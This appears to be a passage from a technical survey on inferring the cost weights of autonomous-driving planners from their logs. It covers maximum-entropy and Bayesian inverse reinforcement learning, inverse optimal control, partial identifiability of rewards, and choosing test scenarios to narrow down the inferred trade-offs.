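| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.02 |
| Converged | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0 |

At convergence both weights are about 1.02, so the planner weights one unit of closeness the same as one second of delay. If the log had shown A 40 times, B 50 times and C 10 times, the weights would have been about 1.15 on delay and 0.69 on closeness, and one unit of closeness would have counted as much as 0.6 seconds of delay.

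In this model, larger weights also mean that the planner departs less often from its top-ranked trajectory. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of the trajectories unchanged but raises the probability of B from 58% to 79%. If the planner chose B every time in the log, the search would increase the weights without limit.

The model fits this log perfectly because two weights are enough to set the shares of three options. With hundreds of alternatives and a few features, the model can match the averages and still get many individual choices wrong, so an analyst should check the predicted choices as well as the averages.

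Matching feature averages also helps engineers who want to imitate a driver. If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches the averages earns the same total reward as the driver, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues take this guarantee from earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It is less useful for an audit, because it doesn't establish whether the learner's weights are right.

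### Generating alternatives for continuous driving

Ziebart and colleagues worked with a network of about 300,000 road segments. Their algorithm computes expected features without listing every route, by working backwards from the possible end points and then forwards from the start. But a car's steering and acceleration can vary continuously, so $Z$ becomes an integral over infinitely many trajectories, which the analyst has to approximate.

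Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, replace the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories. They use recordings of human drivers at two American roundabouts. Their sampler first finds collision-free paths by balancing a pull towards the lane centre against a push away from obstacles, then smooths the paths so that a real vehicle could follow them. Finally, it adds the fastest feasible speed profile for each decision, such as yielding or going first, and variations around that profile. Since every sample is collision-free, the inferred weights describe trade-offs among safe options only.

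The mix of sampled trajectories affects the inferred weights. Suppose an analyst's sampler generates two nearly identical versions of trajectory A. The model now gives A-like driving twice the probability it should have, so the search raises the cost of A to compensate. The weights converge to about 1.25 for delay and 1.48 for closeness, although the planner and its log haven't changed. With ten copies of A, closeness would seem to count 43% more than delay.

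To prevent this, Wu and colleagues divide the range of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. In the roundabout with free-flowing traffic, this raised the log-likelihood of the test trajectories from −259 to −239. An analyst who knows the planner's actual candidates may not need this correction, since any near-copies among them were real options. The need then depends on whether the planner's final choice treats near-copies as separate options, as the formula does.

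Wu and colleagues compared their method with three others that also use the maximum-entropy model but approximate $Z$ differently.

| Method | What stands in for all the alternatives | Training time in minutes, free driving / merging |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Samples generated once | 6 / 5 |
| Laplace approximation | A bell-shaped curve around each recorded trajectory | 60 / 90 |
| Optimal trajectory | The single best trajectory under the current weights | 1,800 / 1,260 |
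| Guided cost learning | Samples from a neural network, redrawn in every round | 40 / 30 |

The Laplace approximation assumes that each recorded trajectory is near a local optimum, but human driving often isn't. Their own method returned the following weights, scaled so that the weight for forward acceleration is 1.

| Feature | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 1 | 1 |
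| Forward jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Predicted distance to the other car | not used | 0.007 |
| Predicted gap at the point where the paths cross | not used | 0.022 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. This may be right, but they divided every feature by its largest value in the data before fitting. If the largest jerk differed between the two sets of recordings, some of the change in its weight comes from the division. An analyst has to undo this scaling to express such weights as a trade-off in physical units. Wu and colleagues also penalized large weights in a way that tends to push weak ones to zero, so a weight near zero does not prove that drivers ignored the feature.

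Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, point out that a finite set of samples may also omit a trajectory with a higher probability than the recorded one. The inferred weights would then make the recording look best only because that trajectory was missing. They therefore run an optimal-control solver, software that computes the lowest-cost trajectory for given weights, after every adjustment to the weights. They add the solver's output to the set of alternatives and accept an adjustment only if it brings the output closer to the recording in features or in cost. In a simulated task where a point had to reach a target around one, four or five obstacles, the method converged after six, two and two adjustments, respectively.

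### Using the planner's own candidates

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) takes its alternative trajectories from a planner instead of a separate sampler. The researchers, who worked mainly at Volkswagen, wanted to tune this planner to drive like a person. In each cycle, the planner searches through combinations of acceleration and steering and produces about 4,000 trajectories on average. It calculates totals for 12 readable features of each trajectory, including jerk, closeness to kerbs and distance from the lane centre.

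A human driver doesn't choose from the planner's list, so the recorded drive $\zeta$ is usually not on it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore project the drive into the planner's action space. For every candidate $\pi$ they compute the distance

$$d(\zeta,\pi)=\int\alpha_t\,\lVert\zeta_t-\pi_t\rVert\,dt$$

where the norm combines differences in position and heading, and $\alpha_t$ discounts later moments. The nearest candidate then stands in for the human's choice. (They can also accept several near candidates, to get more data.) If even the nearest one is too far away, they drop the cycle from training, on the grounds that the person drove in a way the automated car could not. The rest is maximum-entropy IRL with the 4,000 candidates in the partition function, and the method is called path-integral IRL because each feature is an integral along the trajectory.

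Projection can distort the result. In the cyclist example, if a driver passes with slightly more room than B offers and loses slightly more time, the analyst records this as B, and the record omits the extra caution. Dropping cycles also removes the moments when the driver did something unusual, and these may be the most informative. The candidate set also depends on the weights, because the planner discards low-value trajectories during its search. With expert-tuned weights, the nearest candidates were on average 7% closer to the human drive than with random weights.

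When the tuning started from random weights, it reduced the average distance between the planner's best trajectory and the human drive by 73% on a straight test segment and by 43% on a curvy one. When it started from the expert's weights, the reductions were 22% and 4%. The tests used static environments with object recognition switched off, so they did not test how the method handles closeness to other road users.

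If the planner itself was driving and its log includes the candidate trajectories, the chosen trajectory is already on the list, so the analyst doesn't need to project it. An outsider who builds a substitute list has to either project the recorded drive onto it or add the drive as an extra option.

### Weights from optimality conditions

Inverse optimal control, a related family of methods from control engineering, can infer weights without listing alternative trajectories. If a trajectory is optimal, no small change to it can lower the cost. Suppose a car passes a cyclist, and moving ten centimetres further out would have reduced closeness by 0.2 units but added 0.1 seconds of delay. The gain and the loss must cancel, so $0.2\,w_{\text{close}}=0.1\,w_{\text{delay}}$, and a unit of closeness carries the same weight as half a second of delay. If a kerb had stopped the car from moving further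 out, the analyst could conclude only that a unit of closeness carries at least that weight.

Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, use the general form of this reasoning, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions:

$$\sum_k w_k\nabla f_k+\sum_j\lambda_j\nabla g_j=0,\qquad \lambda_j\ge0,\qquad \lambda_j\,g_j=0$$

The gradients describe the effect of small changes in steering and acceleration. Each $g_j\le0$ is a constraint, such as staying within the road edge, and its multiplier $\lambda_j$ is zero unless the trajectory is at the constraint's limit. Recorded data are noisy and rarely satisfy the first equation exactly, so the simplest of the paper's three methods picks the weights that bring the equation's left side closest to zero. The other two assume that the recorded inputs scatter randomly around the optimal ones, and find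 the weights whose optimal plan makes the recording most probable. One of these also allows for errors in the recorded starting state.

All three methods assume that the analyst knows the features, the constraints and the vehicle's dynamics. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control*, Liang, Hao and Mou (2023) instead estimate the dynamics from the same data with a neural network. Their method works with fragments of trajectories, which is convenient for driving logs, but the proof that it finds the true weights requires an infinitely large network and an interval between observations that shrinks to zero. Setting all weights to zero would satisfy the equations, so Liang and colleagues suggest fixing the sum of the weights at one, which leaves only their ratios to find.

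These methods suit planners that keep adjusting a continuous trajectory until no small change helps. They suit PDM-Closed poorly, because a slightly different trajectory outside its candidate set might well have scored higher. The conditions also apply to a single plan, not to the recorded drive. Menner and Zeilinger's model allows for this by letting planned and measured states differ.

### A distribution over weights

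All the methods so far return one set of weights, however little data they had. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution instead. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat recorded choices as evidence that updates a prior belief about the reward. Applied to the weights in the maximum-entropy model, the rule is

$$P(w\mid\text{log})\propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tau_i\mid w)$$

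Their algorithm samples from this distribution by taking a random walk through the space of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much better or worse it explains the data than the current one. This uses only the ratio of the two rewards' probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the distribution sum to one.

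In the cyclist example, with a prior that favours no particular weights, the 100 choices give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.2 around 1.02. The ratio between the weights is more certain, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. It lies between about 0.8 and 1.2 with 95% probability. This would be enough to reject a claim that the planner counts a unit of closeness as two seconds of delay, but not a claim of 1.1 seconds. With a quarter of the data, the interval would be about twice as wide. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for the Bayesian approach mainly on the grounds that a single estimate from limited data does not convey the uncertainty.

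The interval's accuracy depends on the assumptions behind it. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's choice depends only on the present situation, not on earlier steps, so each choice counts as separate evidence. A planner whose cost function penalizes departing from its previous plan violates this assumption. Even without such a penalty, ten planning cycles in one second behind the same cyclist provide about as much evidence as one observation, and an analyst who counts them as ten will get an interval that is far too narrow.

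The original version also assigns probabilities to single actions, while maximum-entropy IRL assigns them to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives one half to the route that begins with a different turn and one quarter to each of the others. The trajectory version better matches a planner that scores complete candidate trajectories.

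Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on software agents with known rewards. Some agents had stopped learning before their behaviour was optimal. Others maximised their reward over a limited number of future steps, much as a driving planner plans only a few seconds ahead. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier IRL algorithm.

### Neural rewards

A neural network can replace the weighted sum. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the first method of this kind. The network learns to give recorded trajectories low costs and other trajectories high costs, and a policy learns to minimise those costs. The policy then generates new trajectories to compare with the recorded ones, and the two training steps alternate until the policy reliably imitates the expert.

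Adversarial IRL trains the policy until a second network, the discriminator, can no longer tell its behaviour from the recorded behaviour. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the discriminator's structure lets engineers extract a reward that still applies in environments with different dynamics. The learner has to act in an environment during training, which for driving usually means a simulator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, write the underlying problem in a form that, with random choice as the reference policy, amounts to

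$$\min_r\,\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\varepsilon H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[r]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the policy, and $H$ the randomness of the policy, which counts in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If $r$ were a weighted sum of features, its gradient would again be the difference between the policy's average features and those in the log. The family therefore rests on the same principle as maximum-entropy IRL and differs mainly in the kind of reward it allows.

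Alternating between two networks is slow and unstable. Chen and colleagues avoid it by training one network to imitate the recorded actions and then deriving a reward from that network. In most of their robot tasks, this made training two to three times as fast as the fastest competing methods. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a paper on learned driving costs, also avoids the alternation. Its network learns directly to rank the positions the car can reach, guided by human driving, collisions and departures from the road.

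A network of this kind outputs a number for each situation and action, but no weight for converting units of closeness into seconds of delay. An analyst could change one aspect of a scene and observe how the number changes, but the effect may differ from scene to scene. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* mentions an adversarial method that recovered interpretable rewards for different styles of highway driving, but a general-purpose network does not provide such rewards by itself.

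Readable features may also help when data are scarce. In Wu and colleagues' free-driving test, the trajectories predicted by guided cost learning were on average 3.73 metres from the real ones, compared with 0.21 metres for their own method. In an unfamiliar place, the distances rose to 46.7 and 0.74 metres. They had only 80 training trajectories for free driving and acknowledge that this was probably too few for a neural network, so the gap might shrink with a larger log.

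### When the driver is a program

Most of these methods were designed to learn from people, and several of their assumptions change when the driver is a planner. People differ in their priorities, so *SocialTraj* (2025) infers a separate angle for each vehicle that expresses how its driver balances their own interests against those of others. Wu and colleagues assume one shared reward and describe their result as an average over drivers. A planner with fixed settings has a single encoded cost, so an analyst can combine all its drives as long as no software update changed the weights.

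Human drivers also have no written list of options or features, so an analyst has to guess both, while a developer can take them from the planner. With the logged candidates, $Z$ is an exact sum and doesn't depend on a sampler. A developer can also set the planner's weights, record some drives, and check whether the method recovers those weights. Rosbach and colleagues could judge their inferred weights only by the driving that resulted. Mehrdad and colleagues generated their demonstrations with known weights, but compared methods by the cost of the resulting trajectories under those weights. This is a weaker test than comparing the weights themselves, because different weights can lead to the same trajectory.

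The model's randomness also needs a different interpretation for planners than for people, where it stands for inattention and changes of mind. Many planners make the same choice whenever their inputs and settings are the same, so if such a planner chose A 21 times, B 58 times and C 21 times, the situations must have differed slightly. For example, the cyclist may have wobbled, or the planner may have predicted a turn. The probabilities then describe what the analyst doesn't know about the situations, and better data on what the planner perceived should make its choices more predictable.

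Maximum-entropy IRL over the logged candidates is therefore the natural choice for an audit with access to the planner's records, preferably in a Bayesian version that shows how far the data narrow down each ratio of weights. An outsider can use the same model with sampled alternatives, but should repeat the analysis with a different sampler to see whether the ratios change. Inverse optimal control suits planners that optimise a continuous trajectory, provided the log contains the plans. A neural reward is more useful as a check on the features. If it predicts held-out choices much better than the weighted sum does, the planner is probably responding to something the features do not measure.

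## What trajectories cannot settle, and how chosen scenarios help

With 100 recorded choices among trajectories A, B and C, an analyst could place the ratio of the two weights in the cyclist example between 0.8 and 1.2, and more choices would narrow the range. But more data of the same kind often does not help, because several objectives lead to exactly the same driving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that IRL shares with econometrics. An analyst who overlooks it may report a trade-off that comes from the fitting method instead of the planner.

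### Objectives that produce the same driving

The simplest alternative to any inferred cost function is one that assigns zero to everything. It is consistent with any log, just as a constant utility function is consistent with any set of purchases. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule it out. Under the maximum-entropy model, 58 Bs in 100 choices would be very unlikely with zero weights, but only because the model assumes that an indifferent planner is equally likely to choose any candidate. A planner with a cost of zero might instead always take the first candidate on its list.

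Scale is another source of ambiguity, because only the ratios of the weights affect the ranking of trajectories. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting money in dollars or in cents. They add that a constant reward at every time step makes no difference either, since the agent collects it whatever it does. In driving, this holds only if all the options last equally long. If a planner compares four-second trajectories, each gets the same added constant, but if it compared whole trips, a constant penalty per second would favor earlier arrival.

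Potential shaping is harder to spot. It changes a reward function $R$ into

$$R'(x,u,x')=R(x,u,x')+\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$$

where the action $u$ takes the car from state $x$ to state $x'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is zero at states where the task ends. Whatever one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over $T$ steps, everything cancels except $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0)$, which depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends.

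Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the remaining distance to the destination in kilometres, so that the extra reward rewards the car for getting closer. On a trip that starts five kilometres away, the extra reward always adds up to five, however fast or smoothly the car drives. An agent that compared whole trips by their total reward would therefore drive the same way with or without the extra reward, even though it looks like a preference for progress, and no log of the agent's trips could show which reward it had.

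Real planners look only a few seconds ahead. Four-second candidate trajectories end at different distances from the destination, so the extra reward favours those that end closer to it, and a planner with this reward would drive faster. An analyst who knows the planning horizon can therefore detect some kinds of reward shaping that would be undetectable in an agent with an unlimited horizon.

The remaining source of ambiguity is features that always change together. Suppose a car follows a lorry at a steady 25 metres per second. Each extra metre of gap makes the car arrive 0.04 seconds later, so distance and delay always increase in the same proportion. If a log contained nothing else, the analyst could infer their combined effect on the planner's objective, but not the weight of each.

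### Two logs that leave the trade-off open

The cyclist example shows how much can remain open. Trajectory A has no delay and three units of closeness, B has one of each, and C has three seconds of delay and no closeness. Suppose that the planner picks B every time. B costs no more than A if $w_{\text{delay}}+w_{\text{close}}\le3w_{\text{close}}$, and no more than C if $w_{\text{delay}}+w_{\text{close}}\le3w_{\text{delay}}$. Together these give

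$$0.5\le\frac{w_{\text{delay}}}{w_{\text{close}}}\le2$$

A million more recordings of the same situation would not change either bound. In the maximum-entropy search, the two weights would stay equal as they grew, because the numbers are symmetric, giving a ratio of exactly 1. The log doesn't justify that precision, since ratios of 0.6 and 1.9 fit it equally well.

The difference matters when B is unavailable, for instance because a parked van leaves no room to pass the cyclist widely. At a ratio of 0.6, the penalty for waiting equals 1.8 units of closeness and the penalty for passing at once equals three, so the planner waits. At a ratio of 1.9, the penalty for waiting rises to 5.7 units, so the planner passes at once, with very little room.

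Now suppose that B has two units of closeness instead of one, and that the planner sometimes picks each option.

| Trajectory | Delay | Closeness | Cost with weights 1 and 0.5 | Cost with weights 2 and 1.5 | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| B, changed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.33 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.12 |

Delay and closeness now add up to three for every option, so each second saved adds exactly one unit of closeness. The cost becomes $3w_{\text{close}}+(w_{\text{delay}}-w_{\text{close}})\times\text{delay}$. The first term is the same for all three options, so only the difference between the weights affects the choice. A delay weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 0.5 therefore give the same predicted frequencies as weights of 2 and 1.5, even though a unit of closeness counts as much as half a second of delay under the first pair and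 three quarters of a second under the second.

Many other pairs of weights also fit the log, including some absurd ones. If the maximum-entropy search starts with both weights at zero, it raises the weight on delay and lowers the weight on closeness by the same amount at each step. It stops at 0.25 for delay and −0.25 for closeness, which would mean that the planner's objective rewards being close to cyclists. An analyst can rule this out by requiring both weights to be positive or zero. The log then shows that a unit of closeness counts for less than a second of delay, but not how much less.

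Features that move together almost perfectly are more common, and the problem is easier to miss because the best-fitting weights are unique. Suppose the changed B has 1.9 units of closeness instead of 2, and the true weights are 1 and 0.5. With 100 recorded choices, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 2.2, more than twice the larger weight. Reducing the error to 0.2, as in the original example, would take about 12,000 choices. An analyst who looked only at the best-fitting values would not notice the problem, but the distribution from Bayesian IRL would show it as a long, narrow ridge.

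### What the theory leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions an analyst who knows the agent's complete policy still cannot tell apart. The answer depends on the behavioural model, the assumed link between the agent's reward and its choices.

| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal: the agent takes only the best actions, and takes all of them if several tie | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
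| Boltzmann-rational: an action's probability rises exponentially with its advantage, assuming optimal choices later | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of one action |
| Maximum causal entropy: similar, but allowing for randomness in the later choices too | The same changes as for a Boltzmann-rational agent |

Moving reward between outcomes can leave a car's behavior unchanged. Suppose a car approaches a crossing without slowing, and a waiting pedestrian steps out half the time. One reward function gives the car a penalty of 4 if the pedestrian steps out and none otherwise. Another gives a penalty of 2 in both cases. The expected penalty is 2 under either function, so the car behaves the same, although only the first function depends on whether the pedestrian steps out.

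For the two random models, the analyst has to know how random the agent is. Otherwise, the analyst can't distinguish large weights with a lot of randomness from small weights with little, and the scale of the weights is ambiguous again.

Recorded trajectories reveal less about an agent's objective than its complete policy would, because they cover only the states the agent visits. The loss is small for the random models, since such an agent eventually tries everything it can reach. An optimal agent's trajectories leave much more undetermined. If a planner never enters the bus lane, we can infer from its log that driving there is not worth the detour, but not whether the bus lane is slightly worse than the ordinary lane or forbidden.

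The theorems imply that an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than one that doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for people who compare pairs of trajectories. If a person errs more often when two trajectories are close in value, their choices show how far apart the values are. Without errors, the choices would show only which trajectory is better. Similarly, in the cyclist example, choosing A 21 times, B 58 times and C 21 times gave a single ratio, while choosing B every time gave a wide interval.

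This extra information may be illusory for driving planners. When a deterministic planner's choices vary, an analyst can infer the strength of its preferences from how often it makes each choice only if the unrecorded differences between situations happen to follow the pattern that the maximum-entropy model assumes. The inequalities above are less precise but don't need this assumption. An analyst could report both the model's single ratio and the interval from the inequalities, and treat the ratio with caution if it is much more precise than the interval.

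Ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining objectives lead to the same conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this holds for both random models if the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit rank every policy in the same order. For an optimal agent, the reward functions that fit agree on the best policies but can disagree about the rest in all except trivial environments. This mattered in the parked van example, where the best option was gone and the planner's behaviour depended on how it ranked the other two.

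Even the favourable result may not hold if the environment changes. Suppose pedestrians at another crossing step out nine times in ten. The reward function that subtracts 4 when a pedestrian steps out now subtracts 3.6 on average, while the other still subtracts 2, so two cars that behaved the same at the first crossing may behave differently at the second. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities of outcomes differ in even one state, reward functions that fitted the old data equally well can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

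These results allow any reward function. Restricting the cost to a weighted sum of four features excludes nearly all of the alternatives, because shaping rewards or moving them between outcomes would usually produce a function that isn't such a sum. The restriction is only as good as the feature list, and it does not remove the ambiguity of scale, of tied features or of a planner that always picks B.

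### Why steady following reveals little

Researchers have studied the same problem in the formulas that describe how one car follows another. The parameters in these formulas are settings of a controller, not weights in a cost, but one can still ask whether different values would have produced the same trajectory. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, analysed four such models. One that researchers often use for adaptive cruise control sets the acceleration to

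$$k_1(s-\tau v)+k_2(v_{\text{lead}}-v)$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the car's speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the car ahead and $\tau$ the desired time gap. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap and a difference in speed.

Suppose both cars drive at a constant 30 metres per second, 45 metres apart. The speeds are equal and the acceleration is zero, so for any positive $k_1$ the time gap $\tau$ must be 1.5 seconds. Both brackets are then zero, so the gains have no effect on the acceleration, and we cannot infer their size from such driving, however long we record it.

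The Intelligent Driver Model, which generates the candidates in PDM-Closed, has the same weakness. Its steady gap depends on the target speed, the desired time gap and the standstill distance. Steady driving at one speed gives one equation for these three unknowns. At 20 metres per second, for example, a standstill distance of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds give the same steady gap as 5 metres and 1.35 seconds. Driving at 10 metres per second would distinguish those two settings, but the model's acceleration limit and preferred braking rate cannot be inferred from steady driving at any speed. In the simplest of the four models, the car reacts only to a difference in speed, so any gap can be steady and neither of the model's two parameters can be inferred from steady driving.

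Wang and colleagues also showed that if the lead car's speed varies enough, perfect measurements of the gap alone determine the parameters of all four models for almost every starting point. This result is local, meaning that it excludes only nearby parameter values. They then fixed one starting point and one speed profile for the lead car, and used an optimiser to search for different parameters that would produce the same trajectory. They found some for the cruise-control model and the simplest model, and for all four models once they allowed small measurement errors. They conclude that a close fit to the data does not guarantee correct parameters.

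The hidden gains can matter a good deal to other drivers. Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*, give a condition for whether a line of cars with this cruise-control model damps a braking wave or makes it worse. It simplifies to

$$\tfrac12k_1\tau^2+k_2\tau>1$$

for damping. With $\tau=1.5$ and $k_1=0.1$, the left side is 0.41 if $k_2$ is 0.2, and 1.31 if $k_2$ is 0.8. One car would amplify braking and the other would damp it, yet the two would look the same while following at a constant speed.

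The same paper fits the model to radar data from a 2019 car on a highway. Three fitting methods reached similarly small errors in speed and gap, which shows that the model can reproduce that drive. Showing that the methods had found the car's actual settings would require agreement on the gains themselves, or a drive with different disturbances. The paper also cites Monteil and Bouroche, who found that some parameters can be identified only with a carefully designed experiment.

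### Halving the interval

Varying the situation helps in all these cases. Suppose the planner that always picked B meets a cyclist whom it can either pass at once, with one unit of closeness and no delay, or follow for one second with no closeness. It will pass if $w_{\text{close}}<w_{\text{delay}}$, so its choice narrows the range for the ratio of the delay weight to the closeness weight from 0.5–2 to 1–2 if it passes, or to 0.5–1 if it follows.

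If the planner passed, the next test could offer a pass with 1.5 units of closeness against the same one-second wait, which would halve the remaining interval by splitting it at 1.5. Seven such halvings would reduce the interval's width from 1 to less than 0.01. Eight different scenes therefore fix the ratio to within about one per cent, although a million repetitions of the original scene did not narrow it.

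A scene in which aims conflict can still be uninformative. The first cyclist example traded five extra seconds of delay against two units of closeness, so the better option changes at a ratio of 0.4. Since the ratio here is already known to be at least 0.5, the planner will pass, and observing this adds no information about the ratio.

The right test also depends on the kind of ambiguity. In the log with the changed B, offering one unit of closeness against one second of delay would not help, because delay and closeness would add up to the same total for both options. The analyst needs a scene where the totals differ, such as three units of closeness against two seconds of delay. In that scene, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the planner will pass 62% of the time if the weights on delay and closeness are 1 and 0.5, and 38% of the time if they are 2 and 1.5.

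Amin and Singh generalise this reasoning. They call ambiguity representational if no behaviour in any environment could resolve it. The scale of the reward, constant shifts and the all-zero reward all create ambiguity of this kind, though they regard the first two as choices of units. Ambiguity is experimental if it exists only because the observed environments were too limited. Their example is an agent in a grid that always walks to square $x$ by a shortest path. It might value only $x$, or it might also value square $y$ a little and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the route. If walls are added that make $x$ much further away than $y$, the agent's behaviour shows how much it values $y$ compared with $x$.

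An experimenter with complete control can provably remove all the experimental ambiguity with a two-stage method. If there are $d$ states, learning every reward to within $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1 takes $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ experiments.

1. Find the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. In each experiment, the experimenter sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates.
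2. Give the agent a choice, in every other state, between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent. The reward of the state is then $1-\alpha$.

With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about ten rounds to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven for the gambles. The experimenter can run the gambles for all states at once, so the total stays below 30 rounds.

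No experimenter has this much control over a road. Amin and Singh acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, and they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. They suggest choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the remaining reward functions. This greedy rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested their approach on a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. When they observed the agent in a single environment, the largest error in the inferred rewards was above 5, even with the best environment and settings they tried.

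A car's log usually comes from situations that nobody chose to reveal its planner's objectives. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares learning from such situations with learning from chosen ones. A person has a hidden general reward, and each task adds a known one. In parking, for example, the known reward is for getting into the space, and the hidden one might include not boxing in the neighbours. If the learner chooses the tasks, it can find the hidden reward to within $\varepsilon$ after a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If it doesn't choose them, there is no general guarantee that it will ever find the hidden reward. It can only limit the number of times its own behaviour falls noticeably short of what the person would have done, and this limit grows as $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ now counts the unknown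 reward parameters.

If an ordinary driving log contains mostly the same kinds of scene, the analyst can predict the planner well in those scenes but learns little more about the weights in its objective. An unfamiliar scene may expose a wrong prediction, and each such error narrows the range of possible weights.

The known task reward suggests another test for engineers who can change the planner's selection step. They could add a bonus to a rejected candidate's score and raise it until the planner switches to that candidate. The bonus needed equals the original difference between the two candidates' scores. Because the bonus has known units, the test also determines the scale of the hidden score, which observation alone cannot do. If a network scores the candidates, repeating the test in many scenes would show how the score depends on delay or closeness. The test would be pointless for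 a planner with a hand-written cost, since the engineers can read the weights.

### Letting an algorithm choose the scenarios

An analyst can see which scene to test next when there are two features with known bounds, but needs an algorithm when there are ten. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) provides one that starts from a Bayesian distribution over reward functions. For each available environment, the algorithm computes the best policy given the present uncertainty, and how far this policy is expected to fall short of one based on the true reward. It then selects the environment with the largest expected shortfall for the next demonstrations. Uncertainty that could not affect behaviour in any available environment does not influence the selection.

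One test of the algorithm used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, where the expert walks to the nearest goal. In a fixed maze the expert always reaches the same goal, so more demonstrations never reveal the other two. The algorithm moved the obstacles between rounds and located all three goals and the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Randomly placed obstacles failed to reveal all the goals and sometimes cut the expert off from every goal.

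Further tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method received 50 demonstrations in total, inferred a reward from them, and trained a new policy on that reward. The table gives these policies' scores in unseen environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
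| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments worked at least as well as using one in every task, and usually much better. The evidence for choosing them carefully is weaker. Careful choice helped in the maze and for the swimming robot, but random environments did about equally well for the other two robots, within the margin of error. A method that merely copied the expert's actions scored 130 for the swimming robot, so a good score there did not require an accurate reward. An analyst with a small testing budget should prioritize variety, and use an algorithm to choose environments when random variation rarely produces the decisive conflict.

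Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) add guarantees to this approach in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure how informative an environment is by how sharply the fit worsens when the weights change. In the log with the changed B, raising both weights together leaves the fit unchanged, so that log provides no information in that direction. Their algorithm first tries each environment to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that provides the most information in directions where earlier demonstrations provided little.

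After $n$ rounds, the worst loss from using the inferred reward, across all the available environments, provably shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of how many environments there are to choose from. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors. The proof assumes a linear reward with known features and an expert whose choices have a known degree of randomness. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantee gets worse in proportion to how far its behaviour falls short of the optimum. A deterministic planner lacks this randomness, so an analyst could use the method to choose scenes but should not rely on its error bounds.

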